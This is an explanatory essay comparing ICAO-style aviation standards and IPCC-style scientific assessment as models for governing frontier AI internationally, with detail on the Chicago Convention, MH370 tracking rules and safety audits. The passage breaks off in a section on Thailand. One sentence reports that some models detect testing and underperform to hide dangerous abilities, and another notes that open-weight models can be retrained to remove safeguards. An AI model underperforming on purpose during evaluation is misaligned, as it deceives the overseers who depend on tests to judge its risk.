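# Aviation-style standards and climate-style scientific assessment as models for governing AI risk internationally

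## Common rules and common facts: what states would need to agree on about AI

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, institutions and shared assessments that states use to deal with effects of AI that none of them can manage alone. Most of it is recent and patchy. The United Nations convened all 193 of its member states for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance only in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). People who design institutions for AI often borrow from two older ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes technical standards that states put into their own aviation law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research in reports that governments accept.

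Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This group changes quickly, so a rule for "the frontier" applies to different models each year. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for frontier models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. These figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 (the UN Panel).

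Developers and governments run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to judge its risk. One evaluation, CyberGym, contains 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known security flaw in real software. The best models of early 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of them, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

### Why some AI risks cross borders

Many harms from AI stay within one legal system. If an employer uses a biased program to screen job applications, courts in the employer's country can deal with the case. International proposals concern harms that a single country's legal system can't deal with.

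The simplest reason for common rules is that AI models easily cross borders. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off users. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall a published model, and a user in any country can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The UN Panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse of these open-weight models as "almost none". It rates their control over closed models as the maximum available, but still insufficient.

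The damage done with AI can also cross borders. In 2026 the American company Anthropic used its Mythos model to look for flaws in widely used software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw let a remote attacker in any country crash a machine in any other by sending it two malformed packets of data. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the first wave of institutional proposals, argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it, because both access to AI products and the effects of misuse cross borders. It gives weapons chemistry and cyberattack as examples.

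A lax state can also undercut a strict one. If one government demands months of testing before release and its neighbour demands nothing, a developer has a reason to work from the neighbour's territory. If the developer moves, the strict state loses the business while its citizens remain exposed to the product. The cost of frontier development weakens this incentive for now, since few places have the computing power to train such a model. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a capability that takes $100 million of computing today would take about $1 million in four years, and far more jurisdictions could host its development.

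Competition can also discourage caution. Suppose two developers would each like another three months to test a new model, if the other also waits. If only one waits, it loses customers and prestige to its rival, so both release with less testing than they wanted. Governments face a similar problem when they regulate. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical gains from AI to make states reluctant to regulate it properly, and note that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. The UN Panel calls this problem, among both companies and countries, a "race to the bottom" and suggests that shared standards could help avoid it.

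To stop racing, each developer has to believe that the danger justifies a three-month delay and that the other will wait too. Research can support the first belief, but the second requires a rule and some way to check that the other side is following it.

### Who builds frontier AI

Very few actors would have to follow such a rule. The UN Panel, citing an estimate by Pilz and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. A cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work as one machine, and developers need clusters to train frontier models. The estimate leaves out clusters that its compilers did not know about, and it assigns computing power to the country where the machines are, which may not be where their users are.

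AI models are spread more evenly across countries than chips are. Institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China produced about a third of these models while hosting 15% of the computing power, so computing power is only a rough guide to what a country can build. Because private firms produced 91% of the total, company managers make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is fit for release.

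An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover nine tenths of that computing power, without a conference of 193 states. But if either country stays out, the other states cannot make up for its absence, however many of them join.

Some other governments do have some control over the hardware. At each of three steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. Ho and colleagues report that by 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using export controls to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China.

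Most governments have users of frontier AI to protect but no developer at home to regulate. Only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs, according to University of Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. In aviation, by contrast, nearly every government has pilots, aircraft or airspace to supervise. ICAO has 193 member states, and the one UN member outside it, Liechtenstein, has no international airport.

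### Agreeing on rules and agreeing on what is known

States that want to deal with these risks together can try to agree on what everyone must do, or on what is true. Ho and colleagues treat these as separate jobs. They list building consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI as one international function, and setting safety standards, helping states apply them, and monitoring compliance as others. Which functions matter depends on the goal. If states only want companies to face similar regulations in different countries, Ho and colleagues think standards and help with applying them are enough, without consensus-building. For the safe development and use of AI, they want both consensus-building and standards.

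Rules between states can be binding or non-binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, the states that formally accept it. A state that ignores a binding rule breaks a legal duty, although there may be nobody with the power to make it comply. A non-binding rule, such as a code of ethics or guidelines that governments endorse, creates no legal duty, and any influence it has comes from reputation and habit. The UN Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from binding legislation to voluntary promises by developers, and noted that those who use them rarely measure whether they have any effect.

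A binding international rule usually does not bind companies directly. Each government has to implement it domestically by turning it into national law, giving an authority the job of supervising it, and paying for inspectors. If a state signed a treaty on AI testing but never implemented it, developers there would be as free as before.

Agreement on facts instead produces a scientific assessment, a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows and how certain it is. An assessment may establish a scientific consensus, which is a position that the great majority of researchers on a question share after examining the evidence. Consensus can include agreement that nobody knows the answer yet. For example, the UN Panel considered differing findings on jobs. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative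 to others, while Danish data showed effects near zero. The Panel took the gap as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and said that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market as a whole.

States can agree on rules without first agreeing on facts, and the reverse is also possible. They can adopt a common format for aircraft call signs without any research finding, because the format only has to be the same for everyone. They can also fully accept a finding and still disagree for decades about who should act on it.

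Rules and facts are harder to keep apart for frontier AI. A rule against releasing models with a dangerous ability requires an evaluation that detects that ability, and the UN Panel gives several reasons to distrust current evaluations. The companies that build the models design most of the safety tests. The answers to a test may have been in a model's training data. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may then underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability. The UN Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Governments may therefore have to write some rules before the science is settled and revise them later.

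### ICAO: rules

ICAO dates from the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which states signed in Chicago in 1944. Its main products are standards, which are technical specifications adopted by its Council. Member states must apply these standards or, under Article 38 of the Convention, formally declare any departure, which ICAO calls a "difference". States write the standards into their own regulations, and ICAO describes interpreting and implementing them as a sovereign responsibility of state authorities. Airlines therefore answer to national regulators. ICAO says it is "not an international aviation regulator" and cannot close a country's airspace, shut down routes or condemn an airline for poor safety. It also differs from the IPCC in that its experts use evidence to write specifications rather than to produce scientific assessments.

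### IPCC: facts

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate change, its effects, and the options for limiting it or adapting to it. The IPCC does no research of its own. United Nations University's *5 things you need know about IPCC* explains that volunteer scientists assess published work, and that experts and governments review the drafts in several rounds. The IPCC sets no rules and does not require states to cut emissions. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may describe the consequences of different choices, but they leave the choice to governments. Governments negotiate their commitments under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, using the assessments as a common base.

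### Five questions for each model

A proposal for "an ICAO for AI" or "an IPCC for AI" could describe many different institutions unless it gives details. Five questions cover most of those details, and they apply to ICAO and the IPCC as well as to the proposed AI bodies.

- *Who decides?* The answer may be governments, experts or companies, and it matters who can block a decision. At ICAO, experts from states and industry draft a standard, a technical commission reviews it, and a Council of 36 states adopts it. At the IPCC, scientists write the reports, but governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. A body for AI would have to settle what role to give the few firms that build frontier models, since they know the most and have the most to lose.

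- *On what evidence?* The IPCC works from published research. ICAO draws on several sources, among them the recommendations of accident investigators, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In AI, much of the relevant evidence belongs to the developers, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

- *How fast?* A new aviation standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree on...*. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for two years, the tasks would become roughly ten to sixty times longer while one standard went through the process.

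- *Who carries it out?* Somebody has to inspect, license and refuse, and in aviation that is the national authority. The UN Panel reports that most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, including those of advanced economies. A good standard is of little use to a government that has nobody to apply it.

- *What happens to a state that does not?* A state that breaches an aviation standard faces other states, which may pursue discussions, condemnation or sanctions under the Chicago Convention, while ICAO sees its own part as helping them to do so. With the IPCC the question changes, because there is nothing to obey: what matters is whether a government that dislikes a finding can water it down or simply ignore it. For AI, somebody would first have to notice the breach. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although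 they think that the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

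## From 1919 to the present: how an international aviation standard is made

ICAO is the second international body to write technical rules for aviation. The first started work in 1922, and its rules bound its member states more tightly than ICAO's do.

### The binding annexes of 1919

That earlier system rested on the Paris Convention, which states drew up at the peace conference after the First World War and signed on 13 October 1919. Its members recognised that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory. They also promised to let each other's aircraft pass overhead in peacetime, provided the aircraft followed common rules.

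The drafters put most of the technical rules into annexes. Annex A covered registration marks, Annex B certificates of airworthiness (a state's confirmation that an aircraft is fit to fly), Annex D lights, signals and air traffic, and Annex E the licensing of crews. Under Article 39, the annexes had the same legal effect as the treaty.

A permanent body, the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), could amend every annex except the one on customs. An amendment needed three quarters of all possible votes and took effect as soon as ICAN notified the member states. National parliaments had no say at that stage, and a new rule bound even the states that had voted against it.

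As signed in 1919, the Convention gave each of the five leading powers the smallest whole number of votes that would let the five together outvote all the other members. With 25 other members, for example, each power would have had six votes, giving the five 30 of the 55 votes. An amendment would then have needed 42 votes, so the five together could have blocked one but would have needed other members' support to pass one. States later changed this formula.

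ICAN could amend the treaty's annexes quickly. The UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1923) records amendments to four annexes from ICAN's first two sessions, in July and October 1922. Changes to the treaty's articles took much longer because each member had to ratify them (formally accept them under its own constitution). Erler's *The Regulatory Functions of ICAN and ICAO* (1964) lists six amending protocols between 1920 and 1935 and attributes considerable delay to the ratification requirement.

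The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it. As late as 1935, American lawyers were discussing whether it could. Some suspected that the treaty would give ICAN "police power", the American legal term for a government's power to regulate for public safety and order, and that the Senate had no authority to give that away. Bouve (1935), in *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention*, accepted that the annexes were fully binding but denied that the treaty gave ICAN police power. He argued that ICAN only wrote a code, which each state enforced within its own territory through its own laws and officials.

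Crew licensing was one of his examples. A member state could license pilots on easier or stricter terms than Annex E set, but licences granted on easier terms were not valid over other members' territory. Each state kept control of its examinations and examiners.

ICAO still divides the work this way. But even on Bouve's reading, ICAN could change a member's obligations to the others by a three-quarters vote, whether or not that member agreed.

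### What changed at Chicago

The American government called a new conference in Chicago in November 1944. According to ICAO, the delegates started from four drafts, one each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and a joint one from Australia and New Zealand. On 7 December they signed the Chicago Convention, which came into force on 4 April 1947 and replaced the Paris system.

The new treaty also had technical annexes, but their legal status was weaker. The states undertook only to "collaborate in securing" uniform rules, and each kept the right to depart from any standard if it told the others.

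There were good reasons to give up the binding annexes. Neither the United States, by 1944 the largest aviation power, nor the Soviet Union had joined the Paris Convention. Any treaty meant for the whole world had to get through the US Senate, where a foreign commission with power to rewrite American obligations was hard to defend. A binding rule on runway lights or radio equipment also puts a state that cannot afford them in breach from the first day.

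ICAN had already run into this. Erler describes its "flexible practice" of avoiding its own rigid procedure by writing departure clauses into its regulations and by issuing recommendations. A radio rule that Bouve cites shows how such a clause could work. From 1 January 1930, every aircraft in public international transport that could carry at least ten people had to have a radio, but the requirement could lapse where no ground stations made the radio useful. At Chicago, states turned such exceptions into a general right to depart.

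Erler counts rules as international legislation only if they bind every party to a treaty, whether or not it assents. The Paris annexes meet this test, but most ICAO standards do not, because a state can decline them except over the high seas.

### The articles that do the work

Article 37 commits states to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their regulations, standards and procedures wherever uniformity makes air navigation easier or better. The word "practicable" allows for some states falling short.

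Under Article 54(l), ICAO's Council can adopt standards and recommended practices (SARPs) and must designate them as annexes "for convenience". The annexes are therefore a way of organising SARPs and are not part of the treaty text. In 1947 ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, defined the two kinds of specification. A standard is one whose uniform application is "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flights, and states "will conform" to it. A recommended practice is only "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it.

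Under Article 90, an annex or amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Council, currently 24 of 36 members. ICAO then submits the text to all member states. It becomes effective after three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval in the meantime. With 193 members, blocking it would take 97 objections, since states that do nothing count in favour.

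Article 38 requires states to declare where their rules differ from a standard, but it also lets them opt out. A state may do so if it finds the standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, and must notify ICAO at once. If the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to notify ICAO. ICAO then informs the other states. Each state decides for itself whether a difference is necessary and needs no one's approval.

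A standard's legal force is therefore somewhat unusual. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), on how the European Union (EU) should act in ICAO, calls adopted standards binding on all member states "in accordance with and within the limits set out in" the Convention, which include the opt-out in Article 38.

Article 33 gives states a reason to comply. A state must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another member issues for its own aircraft, if the issuing state's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, a pilot flying from Nairobi to Mumbai might need an Indian licence as well as a Kenyan one, and each authority on the route could insist on its own inspection of the aircraft's design.

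A state that sets requirements below the minimum loses this automatic recognition. Under Articles 39 and 40, a licence that falls short of the international standard must carry a note of where it falls short, and its holder may fly internationally only with the permission of each state entered. A state with higher requirements than ICAO's keeps automatic recognition, but it must still accept foreign certificates that meet only the minimum.

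Article 12 makes an exception for the high seas. Above its own territory, each state makes the rules of the air and undertakes to keep them as close as possible to ICAO's. Above the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention" (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, UK Treaty Series, 1953), and a state can't notify a difference from them. ICAO applies this to Annex 2, which covers matters such as rights of way and cruising levels, so for this one annex the Council legislates for everyone there. States are still responsible for enforcement. Each must make sure that aircraft carrying its nationality mark obey the rules wherever they fly, and must prosecute violations.

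The drafters had good reason to allow no opt-out here, since two aircraft that meet over the middle of the Atlantic can't each follow their home country's rules on which one should give way.

Article 3 limits the system to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. A fighter and an airliner can therefore fly in the same airspace while ICAO's standards apply only to the airliner. The exclusion meant that the states meeting in 1944 did not have to discuss their air forces at a conference about air transport.

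### From proposal to applicable standard

The Chicago delegates left the detailed rules in draft, and ICAO had to finish them. Its first five annexes, on licensing, rules of the air, weather codes, charts and units of measurement, became applicable between January and May 1949. The nineteenth, on safety management, followed in 2013. ICAO now manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs) across the 19 annexes and six sets of more detailed procedures, and it amends many of them continually.

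*The making of a new ICAO Standard*, on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, describes how a proposal becomes a standard. Individual states, regional bodies, the ICAO Assembly, industry and accident investigators can all raise a subject. The investigators' work has its basis in Article 26 of the Convention, which requires a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory with deaths or serious injuries, and to send the findings to the state that registered the aircraft. ICAO's staff, its Air Navigation Commission and the Council review a subject before it enters the work programme.

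An expert group then works out the text. This may be a standing technical group, which ICAO calls a panel, or a task force or working group. Members come mostly from national aviation authorities and from industry. ICAO needs the industry members because aircraft makers and airlines know what equipment can do, how long it takes to install and what it costs. But they also have a stake in the outcome, and a panel that relies on them may be slow to propose something expensive. States make the later decisions, which partly offsets this influence.

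The panel sends its draft to the Air Navigation Commission, the Council's main technical advisory body. The Commission's members are aviation specialists whom states nominate and the Council appoints. They review the draft and send it to all member states and industry for comment. They then revise the text based on the replies and add an impact assessment and an implementation plan.

The Council votes next. Since 157 of the 193 member states have no seat on it, the consultation is most governments' main chance to influence the wording. After the vote, they can only register disapproval or notify a difference.

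If the Council adopts the standard, ICAO informs states in a "State Letter". The letter invites each of them to register disapproval, or to notify any differences and the date by which it will comply. Two dates follow:

- On the *effective date*, the period for disapproval is over and the text becomes part of the annex.
- On the *applicability date*, which is usually later, states are supposed to have the standard working in practice.

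The gap gives governments time to change their regulations and companies time to buy equipment and train staff. It may be a few months for a change in wording, or years for equipment that manufacturers have yet to design.

ICAO's typical figure of two years covers only the time from the first proposal to adoption. It leaves out the time between the discovery of a problem and the first proposal, and between adoption and the applicability date. Two years is therefore too short an estimate of how long passengers wait for a known danger to be dealt with.

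### Aircraft tracking after flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, with 239 people on board. The Boeing 777 stopped reporting its position less than an hour into the flight. Analysts later concluded from its automatic exchanges with a satellite that it had flown on for several hours and come down in the southern Indian Ocean. Years of searching failed to find the main wreckage.

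When Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, no ICAO standard required an airline to know where its aircraft were throughout a flight. ICAO held a special meeting on tracking in May 2014, and in February 2015 a conference of its member states backed a rule based on position reports every 15 minutes. The Council adopted it in November 2015, about 20 months after the disappearance. The standard became applicable on 8 November 2018.

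The standard applies to aircraft with a maximum take-off mass above 45,500 kg and more than 19 passenger seats. Over oceans, the airline must receive an automatic position report at least every 15 minutes wherever air traffic control does not already get one that often. The Council considered it desirable, but not necessary, to extend the same interval to aircraft above 27,000 kg and to flights over land, so it made that extension a recommended practice rather than a standard.

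Many long-haul aircraft already carried equipment that could send such reports, so airlines mainly had to arrange for the data and for someone to monitor it. They still had three years to prepare. The rule began to apply four years and eight months after the loss of MH370.

A report every 15 minutes narrows a search but may still leave a very large area, because an airliner at 900 km/h covers 225 km between reports. A report every minute cuts that distance to 15 km, and a circle with that radius has an area 225 times smaller. In March 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, which would require new aircraft above 27,000 kg to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress.

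The second rule was much harder to carry out because it required equipment that could detect an emergency automatically, without constant false alarms, and keep working if other systems on board lost power. The Council first set the applicability date at 1 January 2021, then postponed it to January 2023 and again to January 2025, as manufacturers struggled to get approved equipment into new aircraft and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted their work. The final date came almost eleven years after MH370 disappeared, and the rule covers only new aircraft, so older ones can fly without the equipment until they are retired.

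Adoption was fairly quick in both cases, taking about 20 months for the first standard and two years for the second. Most of the delay came afterwards, and it was longest for the standard that needed new technology.

#### How the European Union made tracking law

Making the tracking standard binding on airlines in the EU required a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission adopted Regulation 2015/2338 in December 2015, about a month after ICAO's Council voted, which added the tracking requirement to the EU's existing rules on air operations. Airlines had to have a tracking system by 16 December 2018, five weeks after ICAO's applicability date. National aviation authorities supervise airlines' compliance, as they do for the rest of those rules.

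The EU adapted the text. It required tracking for passenger aircraft above 27,000 kg, although ICAO had only recommended it for the lighter ones. For accidents, it required new aircraft to carry a robust, automatic means of determining where a flight ended, which leaves manufacturers freer to choose a method than a fixed rate of transmission does. The EU also postponed its own starting date when the equipment was late.

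Other jurisdictions legislate through their own procedures and on their own schedules. The requirements an aircraft must meet therefore depend on which state's authority supervises the airline, even when every state involved has accepted the same standard.

### What the opt-out buys, and what it costs

Under Article 90, a government that does nothing accepts an amended standard, and one that does not want it must act to opt out. ICAO can therefore amend thousands of provisions without asking for thousands of ratifications. If each of its 193 members had to ratify each amendment, a standard would come into force state by state, and some states would take years, if only because their parliaments had more urgent business.

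The opt-out also makes membership less risky. A state can join without knowing what the Council will adopt in thirty years, because it can decline a standard without leaving the organisation. This matters a good deal to poor states, which can remain in good standing while declaring that their airports do not yet have the required equipment. The Council benefits as well, since it can set a standard at the level it thinks safe without weakening it to suit the least able member.

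Nearly every state has joined on these terms, probably more for access to other countries' airports and airspace than for the opt-out. The opt-out removed a reason to refuse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had the same right to differ and still stayed out until 1970.

National differences make the rules less uniform. An airline that flies to forty countries has to know each country's differences as well as the annexes, so ICAO publishes the notified differences in supplements. Even a jurisdiction with ample staff finds the system burdensome. The European Commission cites the number of differences the EU has to notify each year as one reason ordinary EU decision-making can't keep up. Another reason it gives is that the papers for a session of ICAO's Council may arrive between ten days and 24 hours before the session starts. The Commission proposed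 that EU governments agree on guiding principles for several years at once and settle the details before each session.

A state with many differences is not necessarily unsafe, because some differences record stricter rules and others only a different way to reach the same result. The Commission notes that a change in EU law can create a new difference from an ICAO standard that has stayed the same. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how much the opt-out has reduced safety.

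The pressure to comply is also uneven. Article 33 discourages departures from the standards for airworthiness and crew licences, because other states may turn away the airlines of a state that falls below the minimum. It does not cover runway markings, search and rescue, or the quality of air traffic control. A state keeps the recognition of its pilots' licences even if it neglects these areas, so it needs other reasons to spend money on them.

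The larger weakness is that states may not declare their differences. Article 38 depends on each government to compare its practice with thousands of provisions and report honestly where it falls short. A state without enough inspectors may not know that it departs from a standard, and one that does know may prefer to keep quiet. Either way, other states see no notice and assume compliance. Under the 1944 procedure, ICAO had no routine way to check, and regular audits of states began only half a century later.

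## From the 1990s: how states are held to the aviation standards

Governments began to check each other's aviation supervision after a crash on Long Island. On 25 January 1990 Avianca flight 52, from Colombia, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. The crew had told controllers that fuel was short but never declared an emergency. The crash led to hearings in the US Congress. *Aviation safety implementation and oversight* (Klang, 2020) places those hearings at the start of both the American and the international checking programmes. American officials had to recognise licences and certificates from states that met ICAO's minimum standards, but they had no regular way to check whether a state met them and could not count on a state that fell short to declare a difference.

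### From ICAO to the pilot

Once a state has put an ICAO standard into its law, its national aviation authority applies it by licensing pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers and certifying airlines, airports and aircraft designs. The authority's inspectors are supposed to check regularly whether licence holders still meet the requirements. If they don't, the authority can fine, restrict or ground them.

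Two states often share responsibility for one aircraft. If an airline leases an aircraft registered abroad, the state of registry is responsible for its airworthiness, and the state that certified the airline is responsible for how the airline flies it. Article 83 bis, a later addition to the Convention, lets the two states agree to transfer duties from the first to the second. But most states that have ratified the article still have gaps in their laws on such transfers, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. These gaps can make it unclear which authority should inspect the aircraft.

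Only a few states build airliners. The others rely heavily on the manufacturer's home authority to judge whether a design is safe, which the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes later put in doubt. Authorities also delegate flight tests to experienced pilots and medical examinations to approved doctors in their own countries. ICAO found that most states do not supervise their flight examiners effectively.

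The usual weak point is staffing at the national authority. About 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, and ICAO names higher pay in the industry as one reason. An engineer qualified to inspect an airline's maintenance can often earn more working for the airline.

### Why differences go undeclared

*Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, the ICAO Council's 2013 report to the Assembly, gives mostly administrative reasons why so many states failed to declare their differences. Most of the states that fell short had no effective procedure for comparing their rules with the annexes. Some provisions could be read in several ways, and translation into a national language could add to the ambiguity. ICAO had also amended the annexes so often in the previous five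 years that many authorities couldn't keep up.

ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states had notified, taking an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable and, in one instance, 45 months. The Council thought these delays might have discouraged states from reporting, since a notice nearly two years old is of little use to an airline.

States now file most differences through an online system. Bentley (2026), writing for an aviation training company, explains that the state must classify each one as stricter than the standard, different in character or less protective, so other governments can see which notices to worry about. By the end of 2024, just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and reporting them to ICAO, but 80% still had difficulty identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the official handbook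 that foreign airlines consult.

Some states want to comply but can't in time. In 2022 the United States, with Thailand as co-sponsor, told ICAO's Assembly that the start dates of certain standards were unachievable worldwide from the outset, particularly where manufacturers had to develop new equipment. The two governments proposed issuing some of these provisions as recommended practices first and turning them into standards later.

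### The American ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the first to respond to the problem. After the 1990 crash, it began to assess foreign aviation authorities, starting with visits to 12 countries. It made the programme permanent in 1992.

Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, officials rate a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the airlines themselves. The programme covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or codeshare with an American carrier (one airline sells seats on the other's flights under its own flight number). Officials judge each country against ICAO's standards, which it has already accepted, rather than against American law.

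Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and those that don't, for example because they lack the laws needed to certify and supervise airlines, are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they can't add new ones, and American carriers can't put their own flight numbers on them. In April 2009, 17 years into the programme, 22 of the 101 rated countries were in Category 2 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

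A rating matters most to a country whose airlines want to fly to the United States, and one government judges all the others. International auditors could ask the same questions of every state, including the United States.

### How ICAO audits a state

In the mid-1990s ICAO assessed only states that volunteered, and it kept the results confidential. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began in 1999, made the audits mandatory. They examine whether a state can supervise its own aviation industry, and do not inspect airlines. At first they covered licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation services and airports in 2005.

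ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements". The first five cover what the state has set up, and the last three cover how the state uses it. The table gives ICAO's average scores, as rounded percentages, for the world and for two of its seven regions.

| Critical element | What the state needs | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
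|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access | 74 | 78 | 85 | 83 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with the annexes | 66 | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| 3. State system | An authority with money and staff | 61 | 73 | 78 | 71 |
| 4. Technical staff | Qualified, trained inspectors | 49 | 63 | 67 | 61 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 64 | 72 | 77 | 66 |
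| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone may operate | 69 | 74 | 83 | 58 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections afterwards | 59 | 63 | 77 | 48 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction, by force if necessary | 55 | 57 | 70 | 36 |

Auditors use a list of "protocol questions", each of which belongs to one critical element and one technical area, such as airworthiness. The 2020 edition had 790 questions. One might be whether the authority has a working procedure for approving pilot training. The auditor marks each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A state that can't produce enough evidence of compliance fails the question, while questions about aircraft design don't apply to a country that designs no aircraft.

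The result is a score for "effective implementation":

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 700 applicable questions and 480 satisfactory answers would score 68.6%. Every question counts equally, so a missing training plan lowers the score as much as a missing airline inspection. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, those that significantly affect the safety of operations.

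The global average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% in 2014, for the 159 states with enough audit data. In July 2026 ICAO put the 2025 average at 69%. The average weights all states equally, so a country with a handful of flights a day counts as much as the United States.

The regions in the table differ little on the elements that a state can satisfy on paper. Western and Central African states score about as well as European ones on legislation and regulations, but about half as high on resolving safety problems. Similarly, global scores for the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points between 2014 and 2024, while those for the last three rose by less than 4. States have found it easier to pass laws and train staff than to make an airline fix a fault. About 40% of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties when an airline fails to correct known deficiencies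 in time.

Individual states' scores can also fall. In the 89 cases where ICAO could compare two successive audits, scores rose in 50, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO interprets this as a tendency to improve with every audit, but scores fell in 44% of the repeat audits, so a good result is weak evidence of how well the same authority will be working several years later.

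ICAO audits states infrequently. It carried out 15 safety audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At that pace it would need about 13 years to visit all 193 members once. It chooses states by risk and reviews some evidence remotely between visits. But it depends on experts lent by governments, and it had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. States postponed ten planned activities between 2022 and 2024. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit.

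States can also prepare to pass the audit rather than to carry out the safety oversight it checks. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often copy its protocol questions into their inspection manuals, but inspectors need instructions on what to verify and how.

ICAO has a separate procedure for the worst findings, which it calls "significant safety concerns". These are deficiencies that pose an immediate risk to civil aviation, such as an authority certifying airlines without checking that they meet the minimum requirements. ICAO tells the state first, then warns the other members, and publishes the concern if the state does not resolve it in time. The consequences depend on how other governments respond to the warning. ICAO identified one new significant safety concern in 2025.

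### The European list of banned airlines

Since 2006, the EU has banned both individual airlines and all airlines from certain countries. The case for a common list of banned airlines became much stronger in January 2004, when a Flash Airlines flight from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt crashed into the Red Sea with 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline over safety problems, but France still let it in. Under the law that followed, the European Commission publishes one list for the whole EU after consulting aviation experts from the member states.

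The EU can ban a single airline for its own safety record, or ban every airline certified by a national authority that the EU does not trust. Most banned airlines are on the list for the second reason. A well-run airline may therefore lose access to the European market because of its regulator's failings, which gives it a reason to press its government for reform.

The list also affects airlines that have never flown to Europe, because European travel companies and insurers consult it when they arrange trips elsewhere. It therefore has some influence in countries that would lose nothing from an American downgrade.

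### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its Department of Civil Aviation had been certifying airlines without adequate checks. The department had few inspectors for an industry that had grown quickly along with low-cost travel. Thailand had aviation laws, an aviation authority and ICAO membership, and its airlines were flying all over Asia.

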